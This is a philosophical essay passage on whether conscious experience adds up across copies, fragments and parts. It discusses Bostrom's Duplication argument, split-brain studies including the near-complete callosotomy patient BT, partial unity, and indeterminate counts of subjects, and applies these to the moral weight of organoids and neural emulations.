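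It is debatable whether an exact copy of a system adds any experience, even when the two don't interact. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in identical physical states. He calls the view that there are two distinct but exactly similar experiences Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. The principle of organizational invariance is compatible with both, because it implies that the brains have the same kind of experience but doesn't determine how many experiences there are.

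Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is that rejecting it has moral consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so on the view that only pleasure and pain matter, there would be no reason not to make it. The problem is much worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Random processes would then have produced every possible state of a human brain somewhere, so if Unification were true, torturing someone could never add to the pain in the universe.

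Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. If the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, most observers who measure it get 2.7 and a few with faulty instruments get 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But in an infinite universe where identical experiences count only once, there would presumably be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7.

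Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who also wrote the story of the scattered brain. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces, one pair at a time, until the brains have traded places. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to jump across the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be a separate stream of experience at each end throughout, whichever one is yours.

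Bostrom's case for Duplication is persuasive, though it rests more on consequences most people want to avoid than on anything we know about experience. The issue matters less for organoids than for computer models. No two organoids are likely to be in the same state, so any experiences they had would count separately even if Unification were true. But an engineer could run exact copies of one partial emulation on a thousand machines, and Unification implies that 999 of them would add no experience.

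### Splitting a computer in two

If copying a brain adds an experience, the new experience must appear at some point in the copying. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines an engineer dividing the computer lengthwise. She first pictures a plane running along the middle of one copper wire, with no current crossing it. She slides a thin insulating sheet into the wire along the plane, then moves the two halves far apart. If she does the same to every wire, memory cell and logic gate (a part that computes one simple function, such as AND), she ends up with two computers running the same program.

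Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation is added, because imagining a plane through the computer changes nothing, and moving apart two halves that are already insulated shouldn't create a mind. No current was crossing the middle of the wire, so the insulating sheet doesn't change the computer's activity, only what would have happened in other circumstances. Before the sheet was added, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterward, each half could respond to its own inputs.

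Bostrom's conclusion fits the account of implementation based on combinatorial-state automata, in which components need rules even for states they never enter. It is awkward for anyone who agrees with Bishop that unrealized possibilities can't affect experience, because they would have to say either that distance creates the second mind or that it was there from the start. The conclusion also means that size alone doesn't add experience. A computer with wires twice as thick has no more experience than the original unless something separates the halves of each wire.

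### Fragments and fractions

The engineer could also separate only part of the computer. Suppose she duplicates every gate but joins the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair, so that nothing larger than a gate runs separately from its twin. Bostrom says this duplicates no experience, because one gate's computation is far too simple to produce any. The engineer then lengthens the separate segments, first to two gates and eventually to a large part of the circuitry. Once a segment is large enough and stays separate for long enough, a fragment of the stream of experience exists twice. Bostrom's test is whether the segment would have produced experience if it had existed on its own.

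Suppose the computer simulates someone who hears a song while tasting soup, and the engineer duplicates only the circuitry for hearing. If that circuitry alone would produce an experience of the song, there are now two experiences of the song and one of the soup. If it wouldn't, there is still only one of each, however many gates she has duplicated.

This proviso stops experience from being divisible all the way down to single gates. Let E be 1 for a segment that would produce experience on its own and 0 for one that wouldn't. If a computer has a billion gates, then

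E(gate 1) + E(gate 2) + … + E(gate 1,000,000,000) = 0,

although E for the whole computer is 1. So on Bostrom's view, experience adds up over complete, separate computers but not over the parts of one. For the same reason, we can't calculate an organoid's share of experience from its share of a brain's neurons.

Bostrom doesn't say how large a segment must be. "On its own" is also ambiguous, because an isolated segment could receive recorded inputs, responsive inputs or none. He also assumes that a segment that would have experience on its own still has it when connected to the rest of the system. People who deny that minds can contain other minds would reject that assumption.

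He thinks experience could come in fractions too. Imagine an AND gate that gives the right output with a probability of only 0.99. A computer made of such gates usually goes wrong. The chance that 1,000 operations in a row contain no error is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. But suppose the computer gets lucky, and every gate does just what a perfect gate would have done. Does it have the experience that a perfect computer would have had?

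If the computer's gates were almost perfect, running the program would presumably produce the experience. If their outputs were completely random, the computer would only mimic the program by accident. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact degree of reliability in between. The experience can't lose its contents one by one either, because every part of the computer is equally unreliable. He concludes that an experience with fixed contents can exist to a greater or lesser degree, so a system might produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 in this sense doesn't feel any milder. There is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones.

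Only the reasoning about fragments applies to partial duplicates as such. A partial duplicate lacks some components, but those it has follow the right rules. Any experience it has may lack most of the contents of a person's experience, but it exists completely. An organoid with a thousandth of a brain's neurons is therefore not a thousandth of a mind in Bostrom's sense. If a partial emulation runs on faulty hardware, any experience it has could both lack contents and exist only to a degree.

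Fractions also raise a difficulty that Bostrom doesn't discuss. Synapses in living brains release their transmitter partly at random. If randomness reduced the degree of experience, a noise-free copy of someone's brain would have more experience than the person. Bostrom could reply that the brain exactly follows its own probabilistic rules, but so does the lucky computer. It falls short only of the program its designers had in mind, and it would be strange if the degree of an experience depended on what they intended.

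Bostrom uses the idea of fractional quantities of experience to cast doubt on the Fading Qualia argument. If the quantity of Joe's experience faded while its quality stayed the same, he wouldn't be wrong about what it was like, and Chalmers couldn't call the case absurd. Bostrom adds that organizational invariance might still be plausible on other grounds. His objection is incomplete, though. The chips in Joe's head are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, so someone who thinks that silicon reduces the quantity of experience needs a reason other than unreliability.

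### Do contents combine like building blocks?

According to what John Searle called the building-block model, a person's experience at any moment consists of smaller experiences, such as a sound and a taste, which could exist separately. If different parts of the brain produce these blocks, we could work out what a fragment of the brain experiences by taking the person's experience and removing the blocks that the missing parts produced. Mallah's shrinking brain loses its experience in roughly this way.

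*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) describes Marcel, who feels warm tea in his mouth, tastes a madeleine and remembers his days in Combray. There is something it is like to have these experiences together, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers suggest that experiences are unified when they are parts of one larger experience. Barry Dainton starts from the smaller experiences and says that a basic relation, co-consciousness, links them.

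On either account, a list of contents doesn't specify which experiences belong to the same subject. Marcel's three experiences could all belong to one subject, each belong to a different subject, or be split between two subjects in three ways, which makes five arrangements. Ten experiences could be divided among subjects in 115,975 ways, all with the same list of contents. So even if the blocks keep their character when they combine, something else must determine which ones belong to the same subject.

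Phenomenal holists doubt that the blocks keep their character. A gray square looks darker on a white page than on a black one, and a note can sound restful in one chord and tense in another. A defender of building blocks can answer that the brain processes the square or the note differently in each setting and so produces a different block. That answer is fair, but it means we can't learn what one part of an experience would be like alone by examining the whole. A whole experience can also include relations between its parts. Someone who hears the song and tastes the soup can notice that the two began at the same moment, which neither Ann nor Ben could notice alone. So the contents of experience are not strictly additive, even if holism is false.

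Roelofs thinks minds can combine and share experiences. If so, a whole could literally have the experiences of its parts. But according to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Roelofs also holds that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject. Three things form seven collections, counting each thing alone, and n things form 2ⁿ − 1. If Roelofs is right, a whole with many parts contains far more subjects than parts.

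### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibers that connects the hemispheres. The operation, a callosotomy, shows what happens when two large parts of a conscious brain almost stop interacting.

The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and it receives signals from the right half of the visual field. When researchers showed split-brain patients something in the left half, the patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

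Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, recount that when one hemisphere of the split-brain patient J.W. saw "hot" and the other saw "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Each hemisphere had understood its own word, but he never combined the words to draw a hot dog. The drawings directly show only what information J.W. could use. If his experience was limited in the same way, the contents of experience in two separate hemispheres don't add up to those in an intact brain.

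Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the traditional interpretation in *Split brain* (2017). Their two patients couldn't compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field, as expected. But they knew when a stimulus had appeared anywhere in the field, and they identified and located it well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt confident. The researchers concluded that the surgery splits visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

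Volz and colleagues replied that the hemispheres could be cueing each other, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. One patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 shown only to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Connections deeper in the brain also survive the operation, and either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand.

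Volz and colleagues think the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. In one experiment they cite, split-brain patients searched an array for a target about twice as fast when half of the array was on each side. People with intact brains gained nothing from this arrangement. So search capacity added up over the hemispheres only after surgeons had disconnected them. This is good evidence that the hemispheres process information independently, but they could do so unconsciously.

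De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, agreed in 2020 that the evidence couldn't settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two, and they still disagree. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) maintain that conscious processes stay unified. Michael Miller, who studies a newer group of patients in Germany, repeated the 2017 task with some of them while tracking their eyes. He found no sign of unified control, according to the abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026).

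### One centimeter of fibers

One of the German patients, BT, still has about a centimeter of fibers at the back of his corpus callosum because his surgeon had to stop early. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients whose callosotomies were complete. They expected him to combine visual information across the hemispheres and to fail at everything else. The table shows his scores on tasks in which one hemisphere receives the signal and the other must respond.

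| Task | BT | Patients with complete callosotomies |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5; 0 of 3 |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8; 4 of 30; 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5; 0 of 1; 1 of 5 |

Another patient, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, though she could locate touches on it with that same hand. BT had no such trouble on any task. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that patients with some fibers left also kept widespread synchrony between the hemispheres. However, synchrony doesn't prove that the hemispheres are communicating. In another abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the same team notes that some sensory and motor networks looked integrated even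 after complete callosotomies.

BT's results suggest that integration isn't proportional to the number of connections. But he is one person, the tests were short, and they took place about six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganized by then. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had selective difficulties when researchers tested them within months of surgery.

Christof Koch argues that the findings support integrated information theory, which holds that at some point in the operation, cutting a few more fibers suddenly turns one mind into two. BT's case is compatible with that, but also with a gradual change that is nearly complete at one end. Bekir and colleagues mention a patient, JKN, who may have had even fewer fibers left and who had difficulty with some tasks but not others. This suggests that functional integration, at least, has intermediate degrees. Miller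 considers it an open question whether unified consciousness is all or nothing, according to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*.

If Volz and colleagues are right, each disconnected hemisphere supports one subject, so the connected brain would have two if the number of subjects were additive. The number isn't additive if the connected brain has just one subject, or if it has three, as Blackmon argues, with one for each hemisphere and one for the whole. Pinto's interpretation avoids this problem because it doesn't treat the disconnected hemispheres as separate subjects.

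### Sharing some experiences

A split brain might also fall between one subject and two. Philosophers usually assume that if experience A is unified with B, and B with C, then A is unified with C. Defenders of partial unity deny this. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* notes that the hemispheres of a split brain seem to share some information, such as emotional arousal, probably because both receive the same signals from below the cortex. Suppose such a patient feels anxious while the left hemisphere sees a dog and the right hemisphere sees a fire. On the partial-unity account, the patient could experience the dog together with the anxiety, and the fire together with the same anxiety, but not the dog together with the fire.

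Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, contrasts this account with those of Bayne, who assigns a split-brain patient one subject of experience, and Elizabeth Schechter, who argues for two minds that belong to one person. Salisbury thinks philosophers have neglected partial unity because it is counterintuitive, not because there is strong evidence against it. On her view, how we should count subjects in such a patient depends on why we are counting.

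Partial unity would affect how contents add up. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two aliens whose brains overlap slightly. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. If we add up what each alien experiences, we get 2,000,002, which counts the motor twice. That hardly matters here, and most people would say there are two subjects. But suppose instead that the aliens share a million experiences and have only one each of their own. Adding gives 2,000,002 again, although there are just 1,000,002 experiences. This looks more like one subject with a small disunity. To get the right total, we must always subtract what the subjects share:

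total = experiences of the first + experiences of the second − shared experiences.

It is hard to know whether experiences are ever shared in this way. The split-brain patient could instead have two separate feelings of anxiety with a common cause, just as two people can be frightened by the same noise. Then there would be two subjects with similar moods and no partial unity. No behavioral test obviously distinguishes these possibilities.

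### Between one subject and many

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if surgeons slowly fused the two aliens' brains, turning a small overlap into a large one, then somewhere in the middle there would be neither definitely one subject nor definitely two. Roelofs had described a similar case, in which someone joins two brains one neural connection at a time. Unless the number of subjects never changes, it must either jump at one connection or change gradually. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it implausible that one tiny connection could make such a large difference. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that the number always jumps, however the brains are joined.

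Schwitzgebel and Nelson's view allows for two kinds of in-between case. The number of subjects could be indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about whether it is, for example, one or two, or it could be intermediate, meaning it has a definite value that isn't a whole number. They argue only that at least one of these can happen, and they admit that it isn't clear what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

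For larger numbers, a fraction may be the wrong kind of answer. They imagine an artificial mind made of a computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet. If the connections were dense, it would plausibly be one subject with many bodies. If they were sparse, there might be 201 subjects. Calling a system halfway between these "101 subjects" would wrongly suggest a crowd of 101 people. It might be better to map which experiences are unified and how strongly, much as a weather map can describe a cloudy sky without counting the clouds.

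Many people find all this inconceivable. We can imagine Marcel's tea and madeleine together, or each on its own, but not half together. If we try, we imagine a faint taste of madeleine that is fully unified with the tea. We also can't imagine half an experience, because there is something it is like to have even a very faint one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand contradicts itself, because to imagine two experiences that aren't fully unified, we would have to bring them together in our own unified imagination. We also can't imagine having Marcel's experience of tea together with another person's experience of a sonata, but nobody concludes from this that the two people can't both exist. A creature with partly unified arms might be able to imagine partly unified experiences if its imagination was itself only partly unified.

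This reply works well against the argument from imagination, but it provides no evidence that in-between cases exist. That evidence has to come from the gradual physical changes, and gradual changes can have sudden effects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that even freezing water and snapping beams pass through intermediate states. They also mention a problem that doesn't depend on imagination. If phenomenal unity is a fundamental feature of the world, and nothing fundamental is vague, then it can't be vague whether two experiences are unified. People who accept both premises could still accept degrees of unity, provided every degree is precise.

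### A thousand microcircuits

Suppose engineers build a thousand silicon copies of small patches of visual cortex, each with 77,000 neurons. Together they have about as many neurons as a mouse brain. At first, the patches run separately, and each receives a recording of the signals it would get from one small part of a picture of a face. Later, the engineers wire the patches together with long-distance connections like those in a living brain.

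The table shows how many subjects there would be on different views, excluding any smaller than a patch. It assumes that a single patch has experience wherever a view allows this.

| View | Separate patches | Patches wired together |
|---|---|---|
| A patch is too simple for experience | 0 | 1, if the whole is complex enough |
| Mogensen's neural holism | 0 | 1, if the activity forms a coherent pattern |
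| Exclusion rule of integrated information theory | 1,000 | 1, if the whole is more integrated than any system that overlaps with it |
| Overlapping minds | 1,000 | At least 1,001, if the whole is conscious |
| Partial unity | 1,000 | 999, if the patches form a row and each shares unity only with its neighbors |
| Indeterminate counts | 1,000 | Perhaps no definite number between 1 and 1,000 |
| Roelofs's view | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 |

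Wiring the patches together also changes the contents of experience. Separate patches might experience at most a thousand fragments of line and shade, and nobody would see a face, but the wired system might see one. If the engineers instead gave a thousand identical patches the same recording, Duplication would imply a thousand experiences of the same fragment, and Unification would imply a single experience.

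To see what follows for moral weight, suppose the patches come from a pain circuit instead, and each alone would feel one unit of pain. Run separately, they would feel 1,000 units in total. If Bostrom is right about unreliable components, and these were so unreliable that each pain existed only to degree 0.3, the total would be 300. Once the patches are wired together, we can't find the total by adding. If there is one subject, its pain could be mild or terrible, and having a thousand parts doesn't make it a thousand times worse. If there are 1,001 overlapping subjects that share their pains, Roelofs and Sebo would count each pain only once. If the number of subjects is indeterminate, there is no definite number to multiply by.

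Uncertainty makes the comparison stranger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the separate patches have experiences and a 5 percent chance that the wired system is a single subject. The expected number of subjects is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

for the separate patches, and

0.05 × 1 = 0.05

for the wired system. The wired system is five times as likely to involve any experience at all, but it would have to matter more than 200 times as much as one patch to outweigh the others. The average of 10 is also misleading, because the patches are so alike that probably either all of them have experiences or none do.

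These probabilities are invented, and Fischer and colleagues' warning about acting on such estimates applies here too. Bostrom's argument about copying a brain in pain supports the narrower conclusion that if a system suffers, running a second, separate copy of it in the same state doubles the suffering. His argument gives no reason to multiply a system's suffering by its number of neurons, or to assign each of its parts a share.
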